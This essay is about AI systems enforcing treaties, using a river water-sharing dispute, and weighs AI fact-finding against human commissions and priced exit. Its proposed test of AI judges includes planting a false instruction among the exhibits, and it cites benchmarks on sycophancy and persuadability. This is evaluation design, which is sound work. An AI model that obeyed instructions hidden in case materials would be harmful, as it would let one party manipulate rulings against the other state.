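Changing the facts and running the case again is a better way to check why an AI enforcer ruled as it did than reading its opinion. Suppose it rules against the upstream state because engineers had warned about the slope. The parties could delete the warnings and run the case again. If the state still lost, either the warnings had not mattered or some other ground was enough without them, and further deletions could narrow it down. A human tribunal can't be tested this way because it would remember its first ruling.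 An AI judge's decisions are therefore easier to experiment on than a person's, even though its stated reasons may deserve less trust.

People would have to do some of the checking. In the Strasbourg study, models that graded legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. They were too generous in grading the hardest step, proportionality, where a court asks whether a restriction went further than its aim justified. A plea of necessity requires a similar weighing of harms. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded other models' answers to a Polish exam for members of a public appeals board and largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the human examiners had found.

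### AI arbitrators in use

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers commercial cases, launched its own platform, which uses an AI system to help decide construction disputes argued only on documents. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award. Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, is a former chief justice of Michigan and used to review complaints that lower courts had ignored key evidence. Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, describes the appeal of a system that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would always have enough time to hear its cases.

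Some judges also use AI models. According to Lawfare, judges at a court in China use them to generate full opinions in civil and commercial cases. In Brazil, a judicial decision drafted with ChatGPT cited precedents that did not exist.

None of these systems is known to have decided a dispute between states. A construction claim argued on documents is more like compliance verification than a plea of excuse, because it often depends on what the contract required and whether the builder delivered it. The companies have agreed to the procedure, and a person still takes responsibility for the award. A good record in such cases would mainly show that AI systems can handle routine claims quickly and cheaply.

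### The nearest tests of excuses

The experiments most similar to judging treaty excuses concern private contracts. *Answering Questions in Stages* (2024) gave GPT-4o a force majeure clause covering fire, strikes, war, shortages and government orders, and asked which categories of event would trigger it. With one prompt the model found three of the five expected categories, and with another it found all five. This tests whether a model can identify the events listed in a clause, but an enforcer would also have to decide whether a particular strike had prevented performance and whether the party could have avoided it.

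*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (August 2026) includes items on excuses in Indian contract law. One concerns the physical destruction of a contract's subject matter and cites *Taylor v. Caldwell*, the English case about a music hall that burned down. Another covers supervening impossibility and commercial hardship. It therefore concerns the distinction between impossible and merely burdensome performance, which also decides many treaty cases. But because each item rests on established authority, a system could answer correctly by recalling the doctrine, without judging facts on which lawyers would disagree.

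#### Why old cases would mislead

Testing models on the famous treaty cases would have the same defect. Language models have been trained on *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* and thousands of pages about it, so a model that rejects Hungary's plea may only be reproducing the result. Changing the names would not help much, because few other disputes involve two formerly socialist states, a shared river and a half-built system of dams. *Judge AI* has a milder form of this problem because its facts came from a real case at the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, as Posner and Saran explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post that Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited. But training on the original case would not easily explain why the model's answers changed when the precedent did.

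The Indus award of August 2026 would be a limited test of models' legal judgment, partly because it is only one case. Models trained before that date cannot have read the award, but they could have read the treaty, both governments' arguments and a year of commentary predicting the outcome.

### A direct test

A better experiment would use invented disputes. International lawyers could write 60 of them, each with its own treaty, negotiating record and evidence, and divide them among impossibility, changed circumstances, force majeure and necessity. Most should have a serious argument on each side, but some should be easy. The writers should adjust the set until lawyers would uphold about half the pleas, so that a system that rejected every plea would be wrong about half the time.

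Fifteen international lawyers from different regions and legal traditions would read each dispute and vote separately on every element and on the result before discussing it. The researchers would compare the AI's estimate with the spread of votes. If nine of the fifteen would excuse the state, a good system should put the chance that the state is excused at around 60 per cent rather than give a definite answer. With fifteen votes, the margin of error on any one dispute is about 25 percentage points either way, so a single result would mean little. Averaged over 60 disputes, the margin falls to about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a system noticeably more lenient or strict than the lawyers.

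*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, provides a sensible yardstick by testing whether an AI grader differs from human graders more than they differ from one another. By that measure, an AI judge would pass if its rate of disagreement with the others did not distinguish it from the fifteen lawyers.

The researchers would then alter the disputes one feature at a time.

| Change to the dispute | What a sound judge would do | What a failure would suggest |
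|---|---|---|
| Reword the pleadings and keep the facts | Reach the same result | The ruling depends on phrasing |
| Exchange the names of the two states | Reach the same result for each role | National bias |
| Add a moving but legally irrelevant fact | Reach the same result | Sympathy affects the ruling where it should not |
| Reverse a fact that decides an element | Change its finding on that element | The system repeats the usual outcome |
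| Hide a false instruction among the exhibits | Ignore it | A party can manipulate the enforcer |

*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries' roles in scenarios about the laws of war that are otherwise legally identical. It looks for differences such as stating a violation as fact for one country and hedging it for the other, and it records which country benefits. Recording the direction is essential because some verdicts will change at random. If swapping the countries changes 20 verdicts in 100 and ten of the changes favour each country, sensitivity to wording could explain them. If 18 of the 20 favour the same country, the system is biased.

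Real country names would be necessary here, since a model is unlikely to have learned a prejudice about an invented state. But the countries' real history could also affect the model's answers, so the researchers could first run every dispute with invented names and use those results as a neutral baseline. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) similarly defines an unbiased answer before measuring departures from it.

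Governments would also try to mislead the enforcer, so some pleadings should be deceptive without containing an outright lie. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models with legal contexts that shift a date, blur the scope of a provision or add a suggestive detail, but never state the wrong answer. In the river case, a pleading might describe the engineers' warnings accurately but place them beside a later report on a different slope. In some versions, one side's pleadings should also be better than the other's, since *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures susceptibility to advocacy in its own right, across 20 models and settings.

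The test disputes would have to stay secret. Once someone publishes them, developers may train on them, and the next model could again score well from memory. The two governments would therefore need lawyers they both trusted to write new disputes each time they replaced the enforcer's model.

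## The view that people should decide and the AI should only find facts

Some people would refuse to let an AI system rule on a plea of excuse even if it matched the fifteen lawyers on all sixty invented disputes, because they doubt its authority to decide. They would have the AI enforcer measure the water, work out what caused a shortfall and apply penalties, while people whom both states accept decide whether the shortfall is excused.

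### Accuracy and authority

Excusing the upstream state leaves the loss of the missing 30 units with the downstream farmers, while refusing the plea moves some of it to the upstream treasury. If the treaty settled in advance who should bear such a loss, the ruling only applies what the states agreed. But hard pleas arise mostly where the drafters left the point open, so whoever rules has to choose which population bears the loss when neither government has answered that question.

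Suppose both capitals need the same 30 units for drinking water, and the AI can predict with 95 per cent accuracy how a panel of international lawyers would choose between them. People in the losing capital could accept that the prediction was right and still ask why it should bind them. A human tribunal could answer that their government agreed to the tribunal and helped to choose its members. Those members must defend the decision under their own names, and the government can decline to appoint them again.

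Governments can also agree to an AI judge, as its supporters would point out, and its rulings would then be legally binding. But a government that appoints an arbitrator after a dispute has arisen knows what the arbitrator will be deciding, whereas one that accepts an AI judge when it signs the treaty commits people fifty years later to rulings on events nobody has imagined. It may also be unable to withdraw without its neighbour's agreement. States do accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, but many reserve the right to withdraw that acceptance.

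Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more favourable to the AI. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by using their own judgment. A sufficiently accurate AI might pass that test. Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Much of the disagreement about AI judges is about whether excuses fall within this exception. Calibrating a gauge surely does not, but deciding which capital goes short of water plausibly does. Since neither country's people can decide for both, the exception supports giving that decision to a body that both can influence.

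### Who decides today

The Vienna Convention limits the grounds on which a state may suspend a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* lists seven, including impossibility and changed circumstances. The convention does not give a court the power to rule on most of them. Articles 65 to 68 instead lay down a procedure:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
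2. The others normally have at least three months to object, or less in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, the state may go ahead by sending them a formal instrument.
3. If somebody objects, the parties must look for a solution by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.
4. If they have found none twelve months after the objection, any of them may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side picks two conciliators, and those four pick a chair. Their report does not bind the parties on the facts or the law.
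5. The state may revoke its notice or instrument at any time before it takes effect.

Only disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart, can go to the International Court of Justice at one party's request. A plea of impossibility or changed circumstances ends in conciliation unless the parties have agreed on a stronger procedure. If a party objected at the end of the three-month objection period and everyone took the full time allowed, the conciliators would report about 31 months after the first notice. States appear never to have used the procedure.

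The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* shows that this weakness was deliberate. Many members considered the procedure a key safeguard, because a plea nearly always depends on facts that the parties may dispute, and a government could use a plea as a pretext. The commission also recognised that the law would be at the mercy of one state if the pleading state could decide alone or the other state's consent were required. In 1963 some members wanted to send unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice. Others thought governments would not accept this, and the commission required only that states seek a peaceful settlement. If that ended in deadlock, each government was "to appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands".

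Rosenne (1971) describes how the idea of compulsory settlement kept coming up during the codification. The 1969 conference added Article 66, which established the conciliation procedure. Paul Reuter, a French jurist, later reminded the International Law Commission (1980) that the commission had not drafted the article.

Some governments rejected even conciliation. Aust (2006) writes in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)* that states' reservations to the convention mostly concern dispute settlement. Armenia's reservation, recorded in the United Nations Treaty Collection, allows the Court or a conciliation commission to consider a dispute only if every party to that dispute consents. The Netherlands objected to a similar reservation by Algeria. Its objection, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, excludes from treaty relations between the two states the provisions to which conciliation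 applies, including Articles 61 and 62. By rejecting the procedure, Algeria therefore lost the ability to rely on the convention's excuses against the Netherlands, although it could still rely on customary law. The designers of an AI enforcer could similarly allow a state to plead an excuse only if it accepts the tribunal.

Force majeure and necessity have even fewer procedural requirements. The Articles on State Responsibility do not require a state to give notice before relying on either, so a government may first mention its excuse when somebody accuses it of a breach.

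#### States acting on their own view

Hungary gave six days' notice that it would terminate the treaty on the Danube dams. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), both sides accepted that Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties at least generally reflect customary law, and the Court called the termination premature. Its judgment came more than five years after the notice.

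In July 2025, Ukraine's government took only days to introduce, adopt and sign its law suspending the Mine Ban Convention, without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Norway, Switzerland, Colombia and several other parties formally objected. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the parties then rejected the suspension at their December meeting. A large political body took a non-binding position within five months.

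Britain considered the same excuse while leaving the European Union. In March 2019 its attorney general told Parliament that a state may leave a treaty that is "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests". Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, connects this to an older theory that a change is fundamental if it endangers a state's existence or vital development. Almost no plea could meet that test if it were read strictly, but Kulaga explains that it restrains nobody if each state decides for itself when its vital interests are at risk. Even a demanding test therefore gives the other party little protection unless someone other than the state making the plea applies it.

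### Dividing the work

An AI enforcer could take over the factual part of a plea and leave the rest to a joint commission, with members from both states and a neutral chair, or to a tribunal. In the summer of the power sales, when the upstream state ran its turbines hard in May and June and had an empty reservoir by July, the division might look like this:

| Question | What the AI certifies | What people decide |
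|---|---|---|
| How much water was missing? | 70 units entered the reservoir in July and 70 left it, so the release was 30 short | Nothing, unless a government disputes the gauges |
| What caused the shortfall? | With the turbines running normally, the reservoir would have held 40 to 60 units in July | What counts as running normally |
| What did the state know? | In April, forecasters put the chance of drought at 40 per cent | Whether that risk obliged the state to keep the water |
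| How long will the shortage last? | The reservoir refills by November in 80 per cent of simulations | When any relief ends, and whether the state owes compensation |

Fact-finding is hardest to separate from deciding when the question is causation. To test whether the power sales caused the shortfall, the simulation requires an assumption about what the state would otherwise have done. If the state had run its turbines hard every spring for ten years and that were used as the baseline, the simulated reservoir would also be empty in July, and the drought would look like the cause. If the baseline were that the state followed the forecasters' advice, the sales would look like the cause. An engineer who chooses between these baselines therefore decides part of the plea. The AI should run every baseline that either government or the commission requests and report all the results.

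The AI should also avoid legal terms in its certificates. It can certify that the lake's outflow has fallen by 60 per cent, which engineers can check, but not that the outflow has fallen "radically", because that is a legal ruling.

People would not have to hear every plea. Under Article 65, a state may carry out the measure it has proposed if no other party objects within the time allowed, and a river treaty could work the same way. The AI would send its certificate to both governments. If the downstream government accepted that a landslide had blocked the outlet, the enforcer would waive the penalty without a hearing.

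### Performance before the ruling

A commission might need eight months to rule. At 30 missing units a month, the two states would by then be arguing about 240 units, or 240 million dollars if the penalty were a million dollars a unit. The treaty needs a rule for those months, and each of the main options favours one side.

| Interim rule | Position until the ruling | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
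| Keep performing | The upstream state releases 240 units that it may turn out not to owe | The downstream state |
| Suspend the penalty | The downstream state goes without the water and without payment | The upstream state, more so the longer the case lasts |
| Pay into escrow | The upstream state parts with 240 million dollars, and the downstream state has neither the water nor the money | Neither in principle, but in practice whichever can better afford to wait |

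The Vienna Convention comes closest to requiring a state to keep performing a treaty it has asked to end or suspend, because another party's objection stops the state from simply carrying out its proposal. *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a 2008 draft by the International Law Commission, takes a different approach for wartime. Under Article 8, a warring state's notice of suspension takes effect as soon as the other parties receive it, although they can still object. A country under attack can hardly wait three months for replies, but a government might start or exaggerate a conflict to use the quicker procedure.

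The best interim rule depends on the plea. Ordering continued performance makes little sense if a landslide has blocked the outlet, and the rule can require at most the water that the outlet can still pass. A state that pleads changed circumstances can usually still perform, so it is fairer to make it continue. Necessity is the hardest case, because water that the upstream capital gives up in July cannot be returned to it the following March. Escrow suits that case better, especially if the treaty lets the downstream state draw part of the money at once to buy water and repay it if it loses the case.

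When Hungary and Slovakia took their dispute to the Court, they agreed in April 1993 to set up a temporary regime for the Danube's water until the judgment. Until the regime was in place, either country could ask for immediate consultation and, if necessary, refer the matter to experts, including the European Commission. They also promised not to ask the Court for interim protection. They did not agree on the temporary flows until April 1995, so treaty drafters would do better to write the interim rule before there is a dispute.

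### Rulings that no state can defy

If a tribunal today wrongly rejected the upstream state's plea that its capital needed the water, the government would probably keep the water anyway and put up with the protests. Being able to defy a ruling limits the harm of a wrong refusal, but it also protects a government whose plea is a pretext. India's rejection of the Indus award shows how little a tribunal can do about defiance, whatever the merits of the plea. An enforcer that no state can resist would stop the pretexts, but a wrong refusal would take full effect.

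Opinio Juris' *Symposium Paper 1* (2007) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Jacob Katz Cogan on "operational noncompliance", meaning breaches that help an imperfect legal system to work. A state may break an outdated rule and so help to change it, or break one rule to enforce another when no institution will. Cogan thinks that some of these breaches are legitimate, but he bases his argument on international law's current lack of effective institutions.

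Pauwelyn (2007), in *Symposium*, replied that most of Cogan's examples are not breaches. Customary law changes when states depart from it and others accept the change, and an injured state may lawfully take countermeasures. In his view, both are forms of flexibility within the law that a legal system needs if states are to take part in it.

Which of them is right matters little for an AI enforcer, because both describe a system in which governments can act first and argue afterwards. If the enforcer penalised every departure from the text, it would prevent the breaches Cogan considers useful, and it could penalise departures Pauwelyn considers lawful before anyone had established that they were. The AI would be the effective institution that Cogan says is missing, but it would help only if it, or the people instructing it, could recognise when a duty had become unjust or out of date.

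### How sure to be before excusing a state

The people who rule on a plea may mistakenly excuse a state whose plea is invalid, or enforce the duty against a state whose plea is valid. How sure they should be before excusing a state depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose that wrongly excusing the upstream state does 10 units of harm, because some farmers lose part of a harvest, and wrongly enforcing the duty does 50, because a city runs short of drinking water. Let *p* be the chance that the plea is valid. Excusing the state has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*), and enforcing the duty has an expected harm of 50 × *p*. Excusing does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than 10/60, or about 17 per cent. If the two harms are swapped, *p* must exceed 50/60, or about 83 per cent. In general, the threshold is the harm of wrongly excusing divided by the sum of the two harms.

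The plea about the river that had shrunk by 40 per cent had an estimated 29 per cent chance of meeting every condition of Article 62. A commission that accepted this estimate would excuse the state if it used the first pair of costs, but not if it used the second.

Even precise measurements of the harm would leave open how much each people's loss should count. The loss of 10 falls on one people and the loss of 50 on another, so adding them up already assumes an answer. The Ukrainian case shows how widely reasonable people can disagree. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), said that the mine ban restricted the country's right to self-defence, which makes wrongly enforcing the ban look far worse. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) warns of grave humanitarian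 consequences from the suspension, which makes wrongly excusing Ukraine look worse. An AI could estimate how many people each choice would endanger, but the parties have to decide how to compare the losses, preferably when they write the treaty and separately for each type of duty.

They should also count the effect on later pleas. If governments know that a plea with a 20 per cent chance of being valid will succeed, they will make more weak pleas. If those extra pleas raise the harm of wrongly excusing a state from 10 to 25, the threshold becomes 25/75, or 33 per cent.

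#### The effect of defiance on the threshold

The threshold also depends on whether a state can ignore the ruling. In the earlier example, wrongly excusing a state does 10 units of harm and wrongly enforcing the duty does 50. If a state with a valid plea could defy a wrong refusal and suffer only 8 units of harm, mostly from protests and lost goodwill, the threshold would be 10/18, or 56 per cent, assuming that states with invalid pleas obey. If half of those states would defy the ruling too, a refusal would prevent only half of the harm they cause, and the threshold would be 5/13, or 38 per cent.

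Both figures are well above the 17 per cent that applies when nobody can defy the ruling. Given these harms, a commission whose rulings an AI enforces should excuse states more readily than a court whose rulings states can ignore. Courts have almost never accepted a contested plea of changed circumstances. That strictness may do limited harm while governments can disobey, but copying it into a system they cannot disobey would be dangerous. The parties can avoid this by writing a lower standard of proof into the treaty for duties where a wrong refusal would be disastrous.

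### Slow, partisan and deadlocked bodies

The practical case against human decision-makers is strong. After the 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, Hungary and Slovakia had six months to agree on how to carry it out, but they failed. Slovakia asked for an additional judgment in 1998 and withdrew the request in 2017 without having received one. Joint commissions can be equally ineffective, as the one between Spain and Portugal was for years. The International Court of Justice suggested in the dams case that a third party might help the two governments, but only if both were flexible.

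Part of the delay comes from arguments about facts, which the AI could shorten considerably. If it certified the flows and causes within a week, the commission would have a few questions left, and the treaty could give it sixty days to answer them. The treaty would also need to set the outcome if the commission cannot agree by the deadline. If the penalty stands by default, the downstream members can keep it in place by voting no, and the upstream members have the same reason to hold out if the plea succeeds by default. A neutral chair with a casting vote removes most of this problem, provided that one government cannot block the appointment. The Vienna Convention's conciliation rules let the UN Secretary-General fill any seat that the parties leave empty.

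The chair then decides most close cases, so the system depends heavily on one person's judgment. Fifteen chairs might split nine to six on the same plea, as the lawyers in the proposed test might. An AI judge would at least be consistent. Defenders of human decision can only reply that when competent people disagree about who should bear a loss, consistency matters less than having a decision-maker both sides accepted for that case.

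#### Approving whatever the AI reports

The other worry is that people would decide in name only. A commissioner with sixty days, a thousand pages of modelling and no hydrologist of her own may adopt whatever conclusion the AI's figures seem to favour. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate.

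Keeping recommendations out of the AI's certificates would help, as would requiring each commission member to write down their reasons before seeing the others'. The treaty could also allow an appeal whenever the commission had made no legal findings of its own, which was the defect that led to the annulment of the *Enron* award.

The parties could also test the commission by having an independent inspector occasionally put a deliberate error into a practice certificate, such as a reservoir holding more water than its walls allow. If the commissioners caught only two errors in twenty, both governments would know that the commission was not really checking the AI's work. This test would reveal inattention to facts but not to law, because a commission could notice every false reading and still accept without question the baseline that decided the case.

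### Appeal, refunds and expiry

Since the upstream state could no longer protect itself by disobeying, the treaty should give it another protection against a wrong ruling, such as an appeal to new panel members. They should be able to review the procedure and, unlike the committee that reviewed the *CMS* award, correct a plain error of law. They could also ask the AI to run its model again on different assumptions. But an appeal adds delay, and the new members may repeat the first panel's mistake if they trust the same faulty model.

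Reversible penalties reduce the harm from a mistake. If the enforcer could only hold money, and had to return it with interest when a state won its appeal, the harm from wrongly enforcing the duty might be 10 instead of 50. With the harm from wrongly excusing also at 10, the threshold for excusing a state would rise from 17 to 50 per cent, so the commission could be stricter. This works for fines and some trade measures, but not for military action or cutting off a city's electricity, and even a refund can't undo a farm's bankruptcy. The enforcer should therefore take no irreversible step until people have ruled and the time for appeal has passed.

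The enforcer's mandate could also expire, for instance after ten years, unless both governments renewed it. The treaty would still bind them, but they would have to enforce it as states do now. A government that believed the system was treating it unjustly could then lawfully leave the system. However, states build such an enforcer to make their promises credible, and those promises are less credible from the start if the AI's enforcement may lapse after ten years. A rising power might wait for the mandate to expire. For that reason, a permanent settlement between rivals, enforced by an AI system, could hardly include such a clause, although it would need one most. The problem is smaller for a river treaty, and the two governments could reduce it by voting on renewal five years before the mandate expired. The downstream state would then have time to build its own storage if the vote failed.

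## The view that exit should be priced or the terms renegotiated

Trigger clauses, AI judges and human commissions all require someone to decide which reasons excuse non-performance. A treaty can avoid that decision by letting a state depart from a duty for any reason if it pays a set price, gives notice or negotiates new terms. In the purest version, an AI enforcing a water-sharing treaty would measure the shortfall and collect the payment without considering what caused the shortfall.

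### The case for a price

Suppose the upstream state could release the missing 30 units in July only by shutting down factories, which would cost it 80 million dollars. The shortfall would cost the downstream state 50 million in lost crops. If the upstream state keeps the water and pays 50 million, it saves 30 million and its neighbour is no worse off. In another year, releasing the water might cost only 35 million, so the upstream government would release it rather than pay 50 million. In both years, the government has a financial reason to make the choice that is better for the two states together, and the enforcer doesn't need to find out how much the factories would have lost.

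A price also means that nobody has to decide whether a 40 per cent chance of drought made the power sales reckless, which was the hardest question about them. If a July shortfall costs the state 50 million, selling the water in spring has an expected cost of 20 million. A government that has to pay will sell only if the electricity earns it more than that.

Economists call a breach efficient when it saves one side more than it costs the other. Posner and Sykes (2011) apply the idea to treaties in *Efficient Breach of International Law*. They argue that if everyone could tell efficient breaches from inefficient ones, states could ignore the efficient ones and punish the rest. But states often don't know each other's costs, so as a first approximation the best remedy is to charge the breaching state for the loss it caused and no more. The charge should be higher only if some breaches go undetected.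 If inspectors detect a third of illegal fishing, for example, the penalty should be three times the harm. An enforcer with reliable gauges would detect every shortfall and could charge just the loss.

The argument for pricing exit is stronger when no state can defy the enforcer, because pricing lets a government whose capital is running out of water immediately keep the water it owes under the treaty and pay for it.

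### When the price is wrong

All of this depends on setting the price at the downstream state's true loss of $50 million. The table shows the outcomes at other prices compared with full performance, in millions of dollars.

| Price of exit | If releasing the water costs 35 | If releasing the water costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The upstream state exits; it gains 15 and its neighbour loses 30 | The upstream state exits; it gains 60 and its neighbour loses 30 |
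| 50 | The upstream state performs | The upstream state exits; it gains 30 and its neighbour loses nothing |
| 100 | The upstream state performs | The upstream state performs, and the two miss a joint gain of 30 |

If the treaty wrongly sets the loss at 20, the upstream state also exits when releasing the water would cost only 35, which leaves the two states 15 worse off in total. A price that is too low causes wasteful exits whenever the cost of performing falls between the price and the true loss.

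The governments could correct this by bargaining. When performance costs 35 and exit costs 20, the downstream state could offer the upstream state 25 to release the water. The upstream state would be 10 better off than if it exited, and the downstream state would lose 25 instead of 30. But the low exit price would leave the downstream state paying for water that the treaty already promised it, and the upstream government would have a reason to threaten exit even when it meant to perform.

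### Trade safeguards

International trade law has the most developed system of paid departures. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization law, lets a country temporarily suspend a tariff promise. Its industry must be suffering or facing serious injury from increased imports, as a result of unforeseen developments and of the country's trade commitments. The Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, adds the terms:

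- The measure may last four years at first and eight in total, with a longer limit for developing countries.
- The importing country must try to offer its trading partners adequate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods.
- If they cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value, a step often called rebalancing.
- The exporters must wait three years before doing so if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure otherwise follows the rules.

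Safeguards therefore combine a price with a test of reasons, and that test can decide a case. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, partly because American investigators had not properly explained how unforeseen developments had led to the increased imports. President Bush lifted the tariffs the next month. An AI enforcer applying this clause would have to judge foreseeability and causation, much as it would under the Vienna Convention.

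GATT's Article XXVIII is closer to a pure price. A country may permanently change a tariff promise without proving injury, but it must first negotiate with the countries most affected. If the talks fail, it may make the change anyway, and those countries may withdraw equivalent concessions. Posner and Sykes see this as a response to hold-up, in which one party refuses consent to extract more than its loss. In the river example, a downstream state with a veto could demand nearly 80 million for a release worth 50 million to it. With a fixed price as the fallback, it could not expect much more than 50 million.

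A country can also break a trade rule and accept retaliation. Europe bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the WTO found the ban unlawful in 1998. Europe kept it, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs at levels set by arbitrators. In 2009 Europe and the United States reached a settlement that kept the ban but let American farmers sell more hormone-free beef in Europe. Posner and Sykes think the ban may have been worth more to European governments than the exporting countries lost from it.

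However, retaliation is a poor way to collect a price. It hurts consumers in the country that imposes it, and a small country may be unable to hurt a large one. Under WTO rules, a losing country pays nothing for the harm it caused before the deadline to comply, which some commentators call a three-year free pass. An AI enforcer that held deposits from both governments could transfer money from the first month, and a small state would collect as easily as a large one.

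### Withdrawal from arms control treaties

Arms control treaties usually charge no money for leaving. Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The word "decides" leaves that judgment to the withdrawing state, which must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. In December 2001 the United States used a similar clause to give six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Russia called the decision a mistake, but no tribunal had to rule on whether America's reasons were good enough.

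An AI enforcer could easily apply such a clause by checking that the notice had arrived and gave reasons, then counting the days. Even the count can be disputed. North Korea gave notice under Article X in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it needed only one more day, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

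#### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The same language appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. States and human officials would enforce the agreement. Under Article XV, a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

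The draft then takes away most of what a state could gain by leaving. During those 12 months, the state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory and into approved control, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These can include sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

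Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.

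Article XV therefore lets a state judge its own reasons but does not release it from the central restriction. That makes sense if one state's superintelligence could kill everyone, as the proposal argues, because no payment could compensate the others. But it gives little relief to a state whose supreme interests really are in danger, for example because a rival is secretly building such a system. That state would have to take Protective Actions itself or rely on the other parties to stop the rival.

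The draft also limits who can change its terms. Review conferences open to every party would meet every three years, but parties outside the Executive Council could only recommend changes. Amendments would take effect by consensus of the Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

### Hardship and the duty to renegotiate

Commercial law offers a way to change a contract without ending it. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on private law, first published its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* in 1994. The Principles are model rules that companies can adopt in their contracts, and two states could copy them into a treaty.

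Article 6.2.2 defines hardship as events that fundamentally alter the equilibrium of a contract, by making performance more expensive or what a party receives less valuable. The events must occur, or become known to the disadvantaged party, after the contract is made. They must also be beyond that party's control, and it must neither have been able reasonably to take them into account nor have assumed the risk. Article 6.2.3 then sets out what happens:

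1. The disadvantaged party may ask for renegotiation, without undue delay and with its reasons.
2. The request does not by itself entitle that party to stop performing.
3. If the parties fail to agree within a reasonable time, either may go to court.
4. A court that finds hardship may, if reasonable, end the contract on terms it fixes, or adapt it to restore the equilibrium.

The last step would help with the river that had shrunk by 40 per cent, because a body with the power to adapt the treaty could set the duty at 60 units instead of choosing between 100 and none. If the governments expected such a ruling, they might agree on a similar number themselves.

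But a court must still find hardship before it can adapt anything, and "fundamentally" is as open to interpretation as "radically". UNIDROIT's 1994 commentary suggested that a change of 50 per cent or more in cost or value would probably be enough, but the institute dropped that figure from the 2004 edition. An AI enforcer that could rewrite terms would also have more power than one that could only accept or reject a plea.

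The treaty can avoid giving the enforcer that power by combining renegotiation with a price, as Article XXVIII does. The upstream state would ask for talks and keep meeting its obligations for six months. If the talks failed, it could reduce its release to any level but would have to pay for the missing water at the agreed rate. The enforcer would only have to count the months and the units of missing water.

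Renegotiation should also be easier between two states that share one river than in most of the treaties Posner and Sykes have in mind. They think renegotiation is most plausible for bilateral treaties on narrow subjects, and often unrealistic when more than 150 countries have made thousands of promises to one another.

### What theory and treaty practice support

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Rosendorff and Milner model why governments would agree to pay for an exit. Two identical countries bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause, then set trade barriers over repeated periods. In each period, an unforeseen shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure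 abandons the agreement. With a moderate penalty, that government instead raises its barriers for a period, pays the penalty, and returns to cooperation. In the model, the two countries choose a moderate penalty, and their cooperation is deeper and lasts longer than it would without the clause.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make treaties easier to conclude, because governments worry less about the initial bargain if they can depart from it later. This would matter a good deal for a treaty whose enforcer nobody can defy, since its parties have more to fear from a bad bargain.

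Two of the model's assumptions fit the river treaty poorly. In the model, each country tolerates the other's exits because it may want to use the clause itself. On the river, only the upstream state will ever withhold water, so the downstream state has reason to insist on a high price. The model also assumes that a country can leave the treaty if the penalty is too high. If no state could resist the AI enforcer, the treaty would survive, and the upstream population would bear the burden of releasing the water or paying the penalty.

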